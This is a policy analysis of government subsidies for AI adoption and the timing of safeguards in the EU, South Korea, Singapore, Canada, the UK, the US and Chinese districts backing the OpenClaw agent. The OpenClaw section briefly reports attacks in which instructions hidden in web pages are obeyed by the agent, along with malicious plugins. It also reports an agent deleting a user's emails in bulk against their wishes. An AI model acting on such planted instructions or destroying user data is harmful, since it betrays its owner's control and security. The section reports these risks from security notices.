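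Two more studies use local subsidies to isolate the effect of AI on new products and productivity. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) relies on 3,231 provincial AI policies and *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) on 1,343. The method assumes that the policies affect firms only by changing how much they invest in AI. That assumption would be doubtful in a study of safety, because a province that promotes AI may also be stricter or laxer in inspecting it.

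In total, 17 studies have a comparison group: four of grants and vouchers, 11 of zones and two that use provincial policies. None has AI incidents, inspection results or documented risk checks as its main outcome. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes official evaluations from the governments that have subsidised adoption for longest. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that subsidised firms are less careful, or that they are just as careful.

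### Firms that exaggerate their AI

Some subsidised firms may hardly use AI. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied Chinese listed firms from 2015 to 2024. They predicted how often each firm's annual report would mention AI from its AI patents, finances and industry, and treated any excess as "AI washing", or overstatement. Before 2021, a firm that used AI terms about 2.7 times as often as predicted was 3.7 percentage points more likely to get an innovation subsidy the following year. It was also 1.3 points more likely to commit a regulatory violation. Regulators' inquiries into such firms rose only after two years.

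Patents are a poor measure of AI use, since a retailer that buys a good chatbot can write about it at length without having anything to patent. The subsidies were also for innovation rather than adoption, and the violations may have had nothing to do with AI. The pattern still matters for studies of safety, because a firm that took the money and barely used AI will have few AI incidents. Counting incidents per firm would therefore make the subsidised group look safer than it is, so researchers need to know how much each firm uses AI.

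### Studies that do measure accidents

Work on Chinese factories shows that researchers can use safety as an outcome. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares cities with more and less exposure to industrial robots and estimates that robots account for about two thirds of the fall in serious workplace accidents between 2013 and 2019. Officials have reason to manipulate accident reports, so the study also uses a household health survey and internet searches about injury compensation, and all three measures gave consistent results. Most of the gain came from existing jobs becoming safer.

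This is good evidence that fast automation can protect people, but it covers all robots, subsidised or not. The gain also depends on the machine taking over a task that used to injure people, which software for screening job applicants doesn't do.

Other studies look at firms under financial pressure. *The Dark Side of Strengthening Tax Enforcement*, by Peng, Huang and colleagues, used the staggered introduction of a tax information system across Chinese provinces and found that firms responded to stricter enforcement by cutting safety investment and increasing workloads. *Dying to Survive*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), set out to test whether a stricter environmental law led polluting firms to cut back on precautions, with industrial accidents as the outcome. A subsidy gives firms money, so by the same logic a generous grant might leave more for testing, while a grant that the firm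 must match could leave less. The designs of these two studies would work equally well for testing which effect is stronger.

### Why incident databases cannot fill the gap

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI, largely from news stories. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and a firm whose chatbot has leaked customer files has every reason to keep quiet. The number of reports depends on three things:

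reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose reports of harm rise from 100 to 300 while use grows fivefold. If the share of harms that gets reported is unchanged, harm per use has fallen by 40%. If that share has halved because journalists have lost interest, harm per use has risen by 20%. The database contains only the number of reports, so it can't show whether harm per use rose or fell.

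The number of times people use AI is also unknown. Australian officials could divide insulation fires by subsidised homes because they had a record of every payment. Surveys of AI mostly count the firms that use it, and one firm may use it a thousand times as often as another. Even among the employees chosen for Britain's training fund, 31% used AI several times a day and 18% never used it.

News reports rarely mention whether a grant paid for the AI system involved. If a government requires grant recipients to report incidents, the subsidised group will look more dangerous because it reports more. A fair comparison needs the same reporting duty for the unsubsidised firms in the study, and a count of uses from each system's logs. Meanwhile, inspectors can use incident databases to decide which kinds of failure to look for.

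## How to check whether safeguards take effect before the money is spent

Nobody has yet measured whether subsidised firms use AI less carefully than others, but anyone can check whether a government pays before it regulates, because the dates are in public laws, budgets and ministry notices. The main risk is using the wrong date, because a safeguard usually has several and governments tend to advertise the earliest.

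A law can enter into force, start to impose duties and allow the first fines on three different dates. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, but the government does not plan to fine anyone under it before 2027. A firm deciding how carefully to test its chatbot has most reason to care about when fines can begin. A subsidy can also have more than one date, since a tax deduction may cover purchases a firm made before the minister announced it.

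The table gives the dates for six governments. The American row covers orders telling federal agencies to use more AI, because the US government has pushed adoption mainly within its own operations.

| Government | Adoption money or orders start | Main safeguards bind | Who checks | Undercut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | October 2025 | December 2027 and August 2028 | The supplier before sale, national authorities afterwards | Paid first, and weakened one duty already in force |
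| South Korea | 2020, with a large increase in 2026 | January 2026, with fines from 2027 at the earliest | Science ministry | Paid first, and suspended most checks |
| Singapore | Company years ending in 2026 | No AI-specific duty on firms using agents; data protection law since 2014 | Data protection commission | No AI duty to undercut |
| Canada | 2024, with an increase in June 2026 | No date for the promised laws | Privacy commissioner, under the old law | Paid first |
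| United Kingdom | June 2026 | No general AI law; data protection law since 2018 | Data protection and sector regulators | Checks may not keep up |
| United States | April 2025 | April 2026 | Each agency's chief AI officer | Dropped earlier duties, then restored most of them |

### European Union

The European Commission published its Apply AI strategy on 8 October 2025. It directs about €1 billion from existing EU programmes to get firms and public bodies to use AI, in sectors from health care to manufacturing. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were then due to apply from 2 August 2026, about ten months after the strategy was published.

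Six weeks later the Commission proposed a delay, and lawmakers agreed to one in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI inside products that EU law already regulates has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The gap between the Apply AI strategy and the first high-risk duties grew to almost 26 months.

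The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, with these two dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

The EU gave practical reasons for the delay. The standards that tell suppliers what counts as accurate enough or well enough tested weren't ready, and several member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would do the checking. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs sharply without giving firms a clear way to comply. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the case for simpler rules but asked lawmakers to keep the delay short and to hold some duties, such as transparency, to the original date. Another objection concerns who benefits from late standards, since Corporate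 Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing them came from companies or consultancies.

A less noticed clause may matter more than the delay. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model with no new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool that reaches its first customer in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Money that speeds up adoption in 2026 and 2027 brings more systems to market in time to qualify. The clause also gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even when that would make it safer. Because software changes often, the clause's effect will depend heavily on which updates regulators treat as significant. The original Act made an exception for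 systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

The Omnibus weakened one duty that already applied. From February 2025, firms that use AI had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to support staff in developing that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers said the old wording burdened small firms. Adoption money mostly targets these same firms, and their staff are often the only people who check what the system produces.

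Lawmakers also strengthened some safeguards by banning AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They gave existing image and text generators only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output.

Once the high-risk duties apply, breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, far more than any adoption grant is worth. But most suppliers of stand-alone systems will assess their own products before sale, and only some biometric systems will need an assessment by an outside body. Payment depends on safety in part of the programme, because Horizon Europe, the research fund that supplies some of the money, reviews projects with serious ethical issues.

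Judged by dates, the EU is clearly paying for adoption before the safeguard applies. There is no good evidence that the adoption money caused the delay, since the standards were already late before the Apply AI strategy existed. The decisions to fund adoption and to delay the safeguard both came from the worry that Europe was falling behind.

### South Korea

South Korea began giving firms vouchers to adopt AI in 2020 but had no general AI law until 2026. The cabinet proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about US$7 billion) on AI in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* (2025). Of this, 2.6 trillion won was for introducing AI in industry, daily life and public services, more than five times the 2025 figure. That included 200 billion won for the public sector and 900 billion won to put AI into 300 everyday products, such as mirrors that analyse skin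 and devices that interpret a newborn's cry. About 90 billion won would go to a new combined voucher, over three times the old voucher's 2025 budget. In the National Assembly debate, critics questioned whether the plans were feasible, as some projects had skipped the usual preliminary review, Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025) reported.

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires firms to label AI output and sets extra duties for "high-impact" systems. The science ministry suspended most enforcement for at least a year, and the planned suspension widened as the start date approached. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that only fines would be delayed, and that officials could still investigate and order corrections during the grace period. By the day before the Act took effect, officials planned to investigate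 only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The US International Trade Administration also says investigations are generally deferred.

A ministry official said the law was meant to guide industry through a new system rather than to punish it, and promised consulting and financial help for small firms. The ministry's help desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks and answered 262 of the 290 online ones within a day on average, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*. Weekly requests fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. The ministry took the fall as a sign of better understanding, which is plausible, but firms that face no fine also have less reason to keep asking.

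Min (2025), a privacy lawyer writing about the draft rules in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, called the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic. Min noted that the ministry had compared the effect of the grace period to a moratorium. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$22,500), or 15% of the largest ordinary voucher, so even a firm certain of being caught would lose much less than it could gain. Min also objected that a company using AI need not take separate measures if the developer has met its own obligations. Vouchers go to companies that use AI, so the duty to act usually falls on someone other than the recipient.

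Min's criticism is strongest for 2026 and may weaken later, since the ministry could end the grace period and raise the fines. Korea also did not give up any earlier AI law. A firm that now labels its chatbot because of the Act probably wouldn't have done so in 2025.

Even so, Korea's duty to consider buying AI took effect while the penalty for using it badly was still suspended. An amendment that came into force on 21 July 2026, half a year into the grace period, requires public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). At that point, industry was still unsure how officials would decide which systems were high-impact.

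The state agency could add a safety test to the voucher scheme without redesigning it. It already assesses applicants, mainly on their readiness and commitment to digital upgrading, and could test safety then. It could also do so before paying the supplier, which, according to the OECD, delivers the system first and then asks for reimbursement.

### AI textbooks in South Korean schools

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would start using AI digital textbooks in 2025. The software was supposed to adjust lessons to each pupil's level and pace. State auditors later examined how the ministry had handled the project, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program* summarises their findings.

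The ministry made the decision in seven internal meetings. It then held 22 meetings and forums with outsiders, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. It ran no pilot. On 31 August 2023 it invited publishers to submit products for evaluation, but it supplied key technical standards only in December, so publishers had to redesign systems they had already started building.

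The ministry planned to make every school use the textbooks but dropped the plan in January 2025, weeks before the school year began, as opposition grew in the National Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut* reports that, around the same time, a teachers' union accused the ministry of cutting special grants to regions where few schools had signed up, which the ministry denied. If the accusation is true, the ministry was directly penalising caution.

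Few pupils or teachers used the textbooks. Roughly a third of schools adopted them. In those schools, an average of 8.1% of pupils used them on ten or more days between March and May 2025, and 60% never logged in. If the adopting schools were of average size, about 2% or 3% of the pupils the ministry had intended the textbooks for were regular users. Of the 513 English and mathematics teachers who answered the auditors' survey, 85.5% had never used them or had stopped. The most common reason teachers gave was that they were little more than paper textbooks on a screen.

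*AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) puts the spending on preparation at 1.41 trillion won between 2023 and 2025, over 15 times the 2026 budget for the new AI vouchers. In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the AI textbooks as optional teaching material, and in June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the government for about 200 billion won. Haste was not the only cause, because political upheaval, including the president's impeachment, also helped end the programme.

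The recorded damage is financial. Teachers and civic groups had raised concerns about pupils' personal data, but the software was used so little that it had few chances to harm anyone. A popular product launched without a pilot and with equally late standards could have done more harm. The programme fits the second meaning of "undercut" because development began before the safeguards were ready. A pilot in a few dozen schools would probably have revealed the lack of interest for a tiny share of the money. The auditors told the ministry to run a pilot next time and to set standards before inviting products.

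In August 2026 the same auditors found duplication and gaps in quality in a second programme, in which the science ministry had spent more than 1.6 trillion won collecting data to train AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026).

### Singapore

Singapore's tax deduction on AI spending first applies to assessment year 2027, which covers company accounts that end in 2026. A firm whose accounts run from January to December can therefore claim for purchases made from 1 January 2026. The finance minister announced the scheme some weeks after that date, so no safety condition could have influenced purchases made before then.

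On 22 January 2026 Singapore also published a governance framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software and accounts they can access. The framework advises firms to limit what an agent can reach and do, name people who approve important steps, test the agent before launch and watch it afterwards, and tell users what it can do. The advice is more specific than an ethics principle and came out before the budget. But it is voluntary and the tax deduction doesn't depend on it, so a firm can claim for an agent that has unrestricted access to its customer accounts.

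Singapore's binding rules are older and more general. The main duties in its Personal Data Protection Act have applied since 2014, and a serious breach can now cost a larger firm up to 10% of its turnover in Singapore. The penalty is a real deterrent against leaking customer data, but the Act does not address an AI agent that pays the wrong supplier or gives a customer bad advice, although contract and consumer law may.

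The commission that enforces the Act is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which also promotes the digital industry and helps small firms adopt technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. This dual role doesn't show that the commission has treated any adopter leniently, but a reader should look at its published enforcement decisions rather than assume it is independent.

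Singapore's government argues that detailed law on a fast-changing technology quickly goes out of date, so it prefers to issue guidance, see what goes wrong and legislate against specific harms. It did this at least once, in October 2024, when parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates. The approach works only if officials find out about the harm, and a firm has little reason to report that it ignored a voluntary framework.

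None of the three meanings of "undercut" really applies here. Singapore never imposed a duty on AI agents, so it had none to drop or postpone. The framework is weak because it is voluntary, and it would be weak without the tax deduction too. At most, the deduction increases the number of firms that the framework fails to reach.

### Canada

Canada's June 2026 strategy rests on the claim that "Trust makes adoption possible". In a survey the government cites, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. Canadians are about evenly split on whether AI is harmful (36%) or good (34%) for society. The government calls low trust and low literacy the "binding constraints" on deeper use.

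If that diagnosis is right, the laws should come first, because money spent before people trust AI will buy less adoption. But ISED lists the adoption money with amounts and the laws without dates:

- C$500 million in financing from the state-owned development bank, to help smaller firms bring AI into their operations
- C$500 million to expand the regional AI programme, which began in 2024
- C$700 million in cheap computing for smaller firms
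- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies risks and evaluates models

The first three amounts add up to 34 times the fourth. The comparison is a little unfair, because loans are repaid and a privacy law costs little to write. But enforcing one costs money, and the strategy includes no figure for that.

Few of the promised safeguards existed when the government published the strategy. The government promised to modernise consumer privacy law, but its previous attempt, a 2022 bill that also contained Canada's first AI act, died when parliament closed its session in January 2025, as did the online harms bill. The strategy also promises a certificate for trustworthy AI products, which officials had yet to create. The safety institute has existed since 2024 but cannot order firms to do anything. The main rule for private firms is still a privacy law from 2000, under which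 the commissioner can investigate and recommend but cannot fine.

One stronger rule applies to the government itself. Since 2019, federal departments have had to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them and publish the results. Officials could take the same approach when they fund private firms, without waiting for parliament.

The government defends its sequence by pointing to urgency. By its own comparison, only about 8% of smaller Canadian firms have adopted AI, against 26% in Germany, and it argues that countries that fall behind will depend on others for essential technology. It also argues that adoption can build trust, since people who have learned to use AI may fear it less. That could be true of literacy courses, but it is less obviously true of a loan that lets a landlord buy tenant-screening software, because tenants will learn about the software only when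 it turns them down. In October 2025, civil-liberties groups and academics complained that a 30-day public consultation was too short and favoured industry. The government could reply that it received more than 11,000 submissions.

Canada is subsidising AI adoption before its safeguards apply. How much this matters depends on when the laws take effect. Canada aims for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, so laws that take effect in 2028 would still precede most of the planned growth.

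### United Kingdom

In June 2026 Britain launched a £200 million fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). In October HM Treasury followed with a package that put far more weight on security, judging by the amounts in its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Budget line | Amount | What it pays for |
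|---|---|---|
| Adoption fund (June) | £200m | Skills, adoption and growth in businesses |
| Sovereign AI Fund, increase | £60m | Direct investment in British AI companies |
| AI Security Institute, increase | £120m | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100m); surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) |
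| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| Research on jobs | £10m a year | How AI will change work |

The four security lines add up to £415 million, twice the adoption fund, but this total overstates how much Britain spends on AI safety. Most of it pays for using AI to defend the country. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre are themselves adoption programmes, and the medical countermeasures would also be useful against a natural epidemic. Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute mainly concerns the safety of AI systems, and the institute concentrates on the most advanced ones.

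None of these budget lines funds checks on what an accountancy firm does with the software it buys through the adoption fund. Existing regulators are responsible for that, chiefly the data protection regulator, which can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its turnover. The law behind those fines has applied since 2018, eight years before the fund. Britain therefore passes a simple test of whether safeguards applied before the money was spent, partly because it has no general AI law that could take effect too late.

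Successive British governments have defended this arrangement by arguing that a medical regulator understands medical AI better than a new AI authority would. The Treasury adds that security gives investors confidence to build in Britain and will help drive adoption. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, answered the first argument by pointing out that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, have no regulator of their own, and that existing regulators lack powers and staff.

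The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the law in one respect by letting firms make more important decisions about people entirely by computer, provided that they tell the person and offer a human review. The Act predates the adoption fund by a year, so the fund didn't cause the change, but it will probably increase the number of such decisions. The most likely risk in Britain is therefore the third meaning of "undercut", in which the rules stay in force but the regulators fall behind. Once the government publishes both figures, readers can check for this by dividing the regulator's yearly AI investigations by the number of firms the fund supports.

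In its study of the Korean vouchers, the OECD advised Britain to pay firms in stages as they prove that they are using the AI, with clear limits on use. This proof wouldn't show that the use is safe, but since an official would already have to look at each project before releasing the next payment, a few questions about testing would add little work.

### United States

American policy is easier to date because the main orders apply to federal agencies and set deadlines. On 3 April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to speed up their use of AI and remove barriers to it. Large agencies had 180 days to publish strategies for doing so. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. This affects the buyer much as an adoption subsidy would, although the company bears the cost.

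The same memorandum contains a serious safeguard for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal, material or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it, make sure people can intervene, offer those affected a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to meet these requirements. After that they have to stop using any high-impact system that falls short, unless they have a waiver.

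Having to stop using a system is a stronger consequence than most firms face in the other five countries, but the timing is weaker, because the plans for faster adoption were due six months before the protections. OpenAI made its $1 offer before either deadline.

OMB under President Biden had already ordered similar practices in March 2024, with a deadline of 1 December 2024 and extensions of up to a year. The 2025 memorandum replaced that order four months after the deadline, so practices that agencies should already have had in place became optional for another year. It also dropped the 2024 requirements to look for discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, to notify people whom a decision had harmed and, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI.

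The administration argued that the earlier rules had burdened agencies with too much process and denied the public useful tools, but it kept more of those rules than many people had expected. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, saw the memorandum as a sign that the parties agreed on the basic ideas, but questioned whether agencies would carry them out.

The waivers are a good reason for that doubt. After a written risk assessment, an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency in a hurry could interpret the second ground very broadly. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so refusing a waiver slows the officer's own programme.

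The rules give some protection against abuse. The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Agencies also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Dividing an agency's waivers by its number of high-impact uses gives its waiver rate. An agency that handles benefits, policing or immigration but lists few high-impact uses deserves a closer look.

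The United States is therefore the clearest case of the first meaning, a dropped safeguard, although it restored most of what it dropped. The link to adoption is explicit because the same document ordered faster use and replaced the old protections.

### When the safeguard is late, should the money wait?

Late technical standards held up both the EU's duties for high-risk AI and the Korean textbooks. The EU postponed the duties, while the Korean ministry kept its launch date and left publishers to rebuild their products. Neither the EU nor South Korea held back the adoption money until the standards were ready.

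Postponing a duty can be fairer, since fining firms for missing an undefined standard is arbitrary. But funders can delay part of the money along with the duty. When the Commission drafted the AI Act, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. If the €1 billion of Apply AI money were spread evenly across uses, funding the high-risk ones only once the duties apply would delay €50 million to €150 million, and the rest could go out on time.

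Waiting would delay some of the most valuable uses of AI. ISED gives the example of a Toronto hospital where an AI system warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. After the hospital introduced it, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26%. The study was not a randomised trial, but if the system caused even half of that fall, a two-year wait for one like it would lead to avoidable deaths. Hospitals already have ethics boards, medical device rules and staff who count deaths, so a government could reasonably fund their systems before the AI rules apply. Recruitment agencies usually have no comparable checks, and the people their software wrongly rejects seldom find out why.

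## A worked case: Chinese city subsidies for AI agents in 2026

In March 2026, several district governments in China offered money to people and firms that used an AI agent called OpenClaw, while national agencies were warning the public about the same program. The offers and the warnings came within days of each other.

### The 70% target

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan's targets are more than 70% take-up of "next-generation intelligent terminals, agents, and other applications" by 2027, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, and more than 90% by 2030. Local governments have copied the figures. Chongqing's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), also sets a target of more than 90% by 2030.

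It is unclear what the target measures. A phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as an agent that pays a company's bills, and in May 2026 officials were still promising indicators for agents. The plan also calls for AI to be safe but sets no numerical target for safety, such as the share of agents tested.

Local officials had other encouragement. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which China's industry ministry (MIIT) issued with other agencies around the start of 2026, stressed AI agents. The central government's work report mentioned them for the first time in March. In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*, an official in an eastern province said that officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind".

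### What OpenClaw does with a computer

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free program whose code anyone can change. It links a separate AI model, from a company such as OpenAI or Moonshot, to a messaging app. A user can text an instruction from a phone, and the model works out the steps. OpenClaw then carries them out on the user's computer by opening files, running commands or taking over the keyboard and mouse. One user told Nikkei Asia that on his way home he had asked it to find a way to earn money from articles, and that he found a ten-page manual on his screen when he arrived.

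To work like this, OpenClaw needs the user's passwords, browser history and files, along with the access keys that let software use paid services. If a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can ignore it. An agent may already have acted on it. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a Chinese university's notice to its staff and students, lists five ways this can go wrong:

- Older versions accepted connections from other machines by default, so a stranger on the internet could reach the controls.
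- An attacker can hide instructions in a web page. The agent reads the page and may obey them as if they came from its owner.
- The agent may misunderstand a request and delete emails or business data.
- Some plugins, which add functions to the program, steal keys or give an attacker control of the machine.
- People who charge to install OpenClaw for others may put in a back door while they are at it.

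Misunderstanding a request requires no attacker at all, so a firm cannot remove that risk by shutting intruders out.

The risk analysis *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* reports that researchers had disclosed at least 110 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by the end of February, three of them with public code showing how to exploit them. It also cites a count by the security company SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 installations that anyone on the internet could detect. The university's notice gives a later figure of more than 340,000 worldwide, and both figures cover exposed installations whether or not they were attacked.

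ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes the theft of configuration files and keys, and a Meta employee who could not stop the agent from deleting emails in bulk. The bulletin appeared on 25 February, before any Chinese district had offered a subsidy.

### Longgang's ten clauses

Longgang is a manufacturing district of Shenzhen with about 13,000 AI and robotics firms, nearly a fifth of the city's total, as Yan (2026) reports in *广东省委深改委点名支持深圳龙岗*. On 7 March 2026 the district government published draft measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", businesses in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a staff. The table summarises the draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*.

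| Clause | What the district would support | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free installation at "lobster service zones" (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster); work on code, plugins and robot applications | 2m yuan for developers |
| 2 | Public data with personal details removed; data services; "lobster boxes", storage devices with OpenClaw ready to run | 50% of data services, 30% of a box |
| 3 | "Digital employee" vouchers for firms that buy or build agents | 40% of the project, up to 2m yuan a year |
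| 4 | Showcase projects in manufacturing, government, business parks and health care | 30% of costs, up to 1m yuan |
| 5 | Fees for using AI models to create content | 30%, up to 1m yuan a year |
| 6 | Computing for new one-person companies; leading demonstration projects | Three months free; 50% of a project, up to 4m yuan |
| 7 | Graduates who move in, lodging, offices, and operators of one-person-company communities | 100,000 yuan a graduate; 4m yuan a year for an operator |
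| 8 | Shares in young one-person companies | 10m yuan invested |
| 9 | Help with selling abroad | Part of the export insurance premium |
| 10 | Competition prizes | 500,000 yuan a team |

Two million yuan is about US$289,000. A firm would need a project worth 5 million yuan to collect that much through the vouchers.

None of the ten clauses makes payment depend on security. Clause 2 comes closest, with the removal of personal details from public data, but this protects the people in the government's files, not the firm's own customers. Clause 9 offers exporters advice on compliance. The lobster boxes may help a little. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, writes in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns* that Longgang markets one such device as keeping data on the user's own network. An agent on that network can still email the data to somebody else.

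The vouchers have one advantage over a flat payment per installation, because they cover a share of the whole project. A firm that spent an extra 50,000 yuan on access controls and testing could claim back 20,000, provided officials accepted the expense. With a flat payment, it would bear the full 50,000. But the draft did not require firms to spend anything on security, and it did not name anyone to check.

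Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, followed on 9 March, when its high-tech zone published 12 draft measures. The largest amount, 5 million yuan (about US$726,000), was for technical breakthroughs in areas such as robots and smart inspection, according to the Wuxi government (2026). The zone also offered up to 1 million yuan for leading an open-source framework or writing an industry standard, and up to three years of rent-free offices for one-person companies. CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* also lists up to 300,000 yuan a year for one-person companies that used local computing centres.

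These payments reward inventing something or moving to Wuxi. One offered 500,000 yuan to projects that won national approval and developed specialised industrial models. If "approval" means China's registration of generative AI services, developers would have had to pass a security assessment first. But that assessment deals largely with what a model writes, while the main danger with OpenClaw is what it does to a computer.

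Cheng (2026) found in *China's OpenClaw push* that six districts published draft subsidy policies within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan per recipient. Nearly all the drafts combined free installation, subsidised computing and support for one-person companies. Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specific to OpenClaw, although Shanghai ran a competition for developers.

### Warnings in the same week

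Longgang's officials had reason to know about the dangers. Regulators and state media had been raising security concerns for about a month when the draft came out, Baptista reported. On 10 March, three days after the draft, China's national computer emergency team issued a formal alert calling OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). The team warned of leaked credentials, accidental deletion and poisoned plugins. It also said that careless installation and use had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

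On 14 March, four days after the alert, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot. Moonshot's engineers installed the program free for attendees and handed out trial access to the company's own version.

The central government was stricter with its own organisations, though reports differ on how strict. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* describes warnings to government agencies and state-owned firms against installing OpenClaw on work devices, while UGM (2026), an Indonesian university, describes a ban that also covered major banks. Both accounts are second-hand, and a state bank may treat a warning from Beijing much like a ban.

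On 22 March the emergency team and a national cybersecurity association published guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that the two bodies had pointed out that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. From then on, any district could have made its subsidy conditional on following the guidelines.

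### What became of the drafts

Longgang took comments on the draft until 6 April. The draft left the start date blank, and the district does not appear to have published a final version. Some of the ideas went ahead anyway. In June Longgang ran a free seven-day course for 40 would-be founders and, as in clause 7, offered two months' free lodging to those who then set up a company there. Luo (2026) reports in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名* that the students built their agents on Coze. Agents on this ByteDance platform normally run on the company's servers, so a beginner's mistake is less likely to wipe a laptop.

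In September the district launched an AI assistant for businesses and gave away 100 billion tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Yan reported that each firm could claim up to 1 billion, worth about 10,000 yuan, by scanning a code and logging in. If every firm took the maximum, the tokens would run out after 100 firms, so the giveaway was worth about 1 million yuan in total, half the most a single firm could get in vouchers under the March draft.

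Guangdong province then made Longgang an official test zone for AI and robots. The zone's plan, which Yan described in October, aims for more than 90% take-up of agents and smart devices by 2028, two years ahead of the national target. The plan's wording on safety amounts to a slogan about security as a "backstop". Yan's September article on the zone, published just before the launch, had listed data security, liability and the strictness of regulation as problems Longgang still had to solve.

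### National rules up to December 2026

Two months after Longgang's draft, on 8 May, China's internet regulator, its planning commission and its industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. These divide decisions into those that only the user may take, those that an agent may take with permission, and those that it may take by itself, and they give the user the final say. (That is control by a user over everyday software, and China's position on human control of far more capable AI is a separate matter.)

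In sensitive sectors, the guidelines call for regulators to decide where agents may operate and to use registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. A small firm that installs an agent to answer its email would therefore come under the lighter rules, even though the agent may hold the passwords to the firm's bank account.

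The May guidelines are more specific than an ethics principle but are not binding. They set no date from which firms must comply and no penalty of their own. An official who introduced them connected them to the 70% target, and 19 of the 38 points describe uses the government wants to promote.

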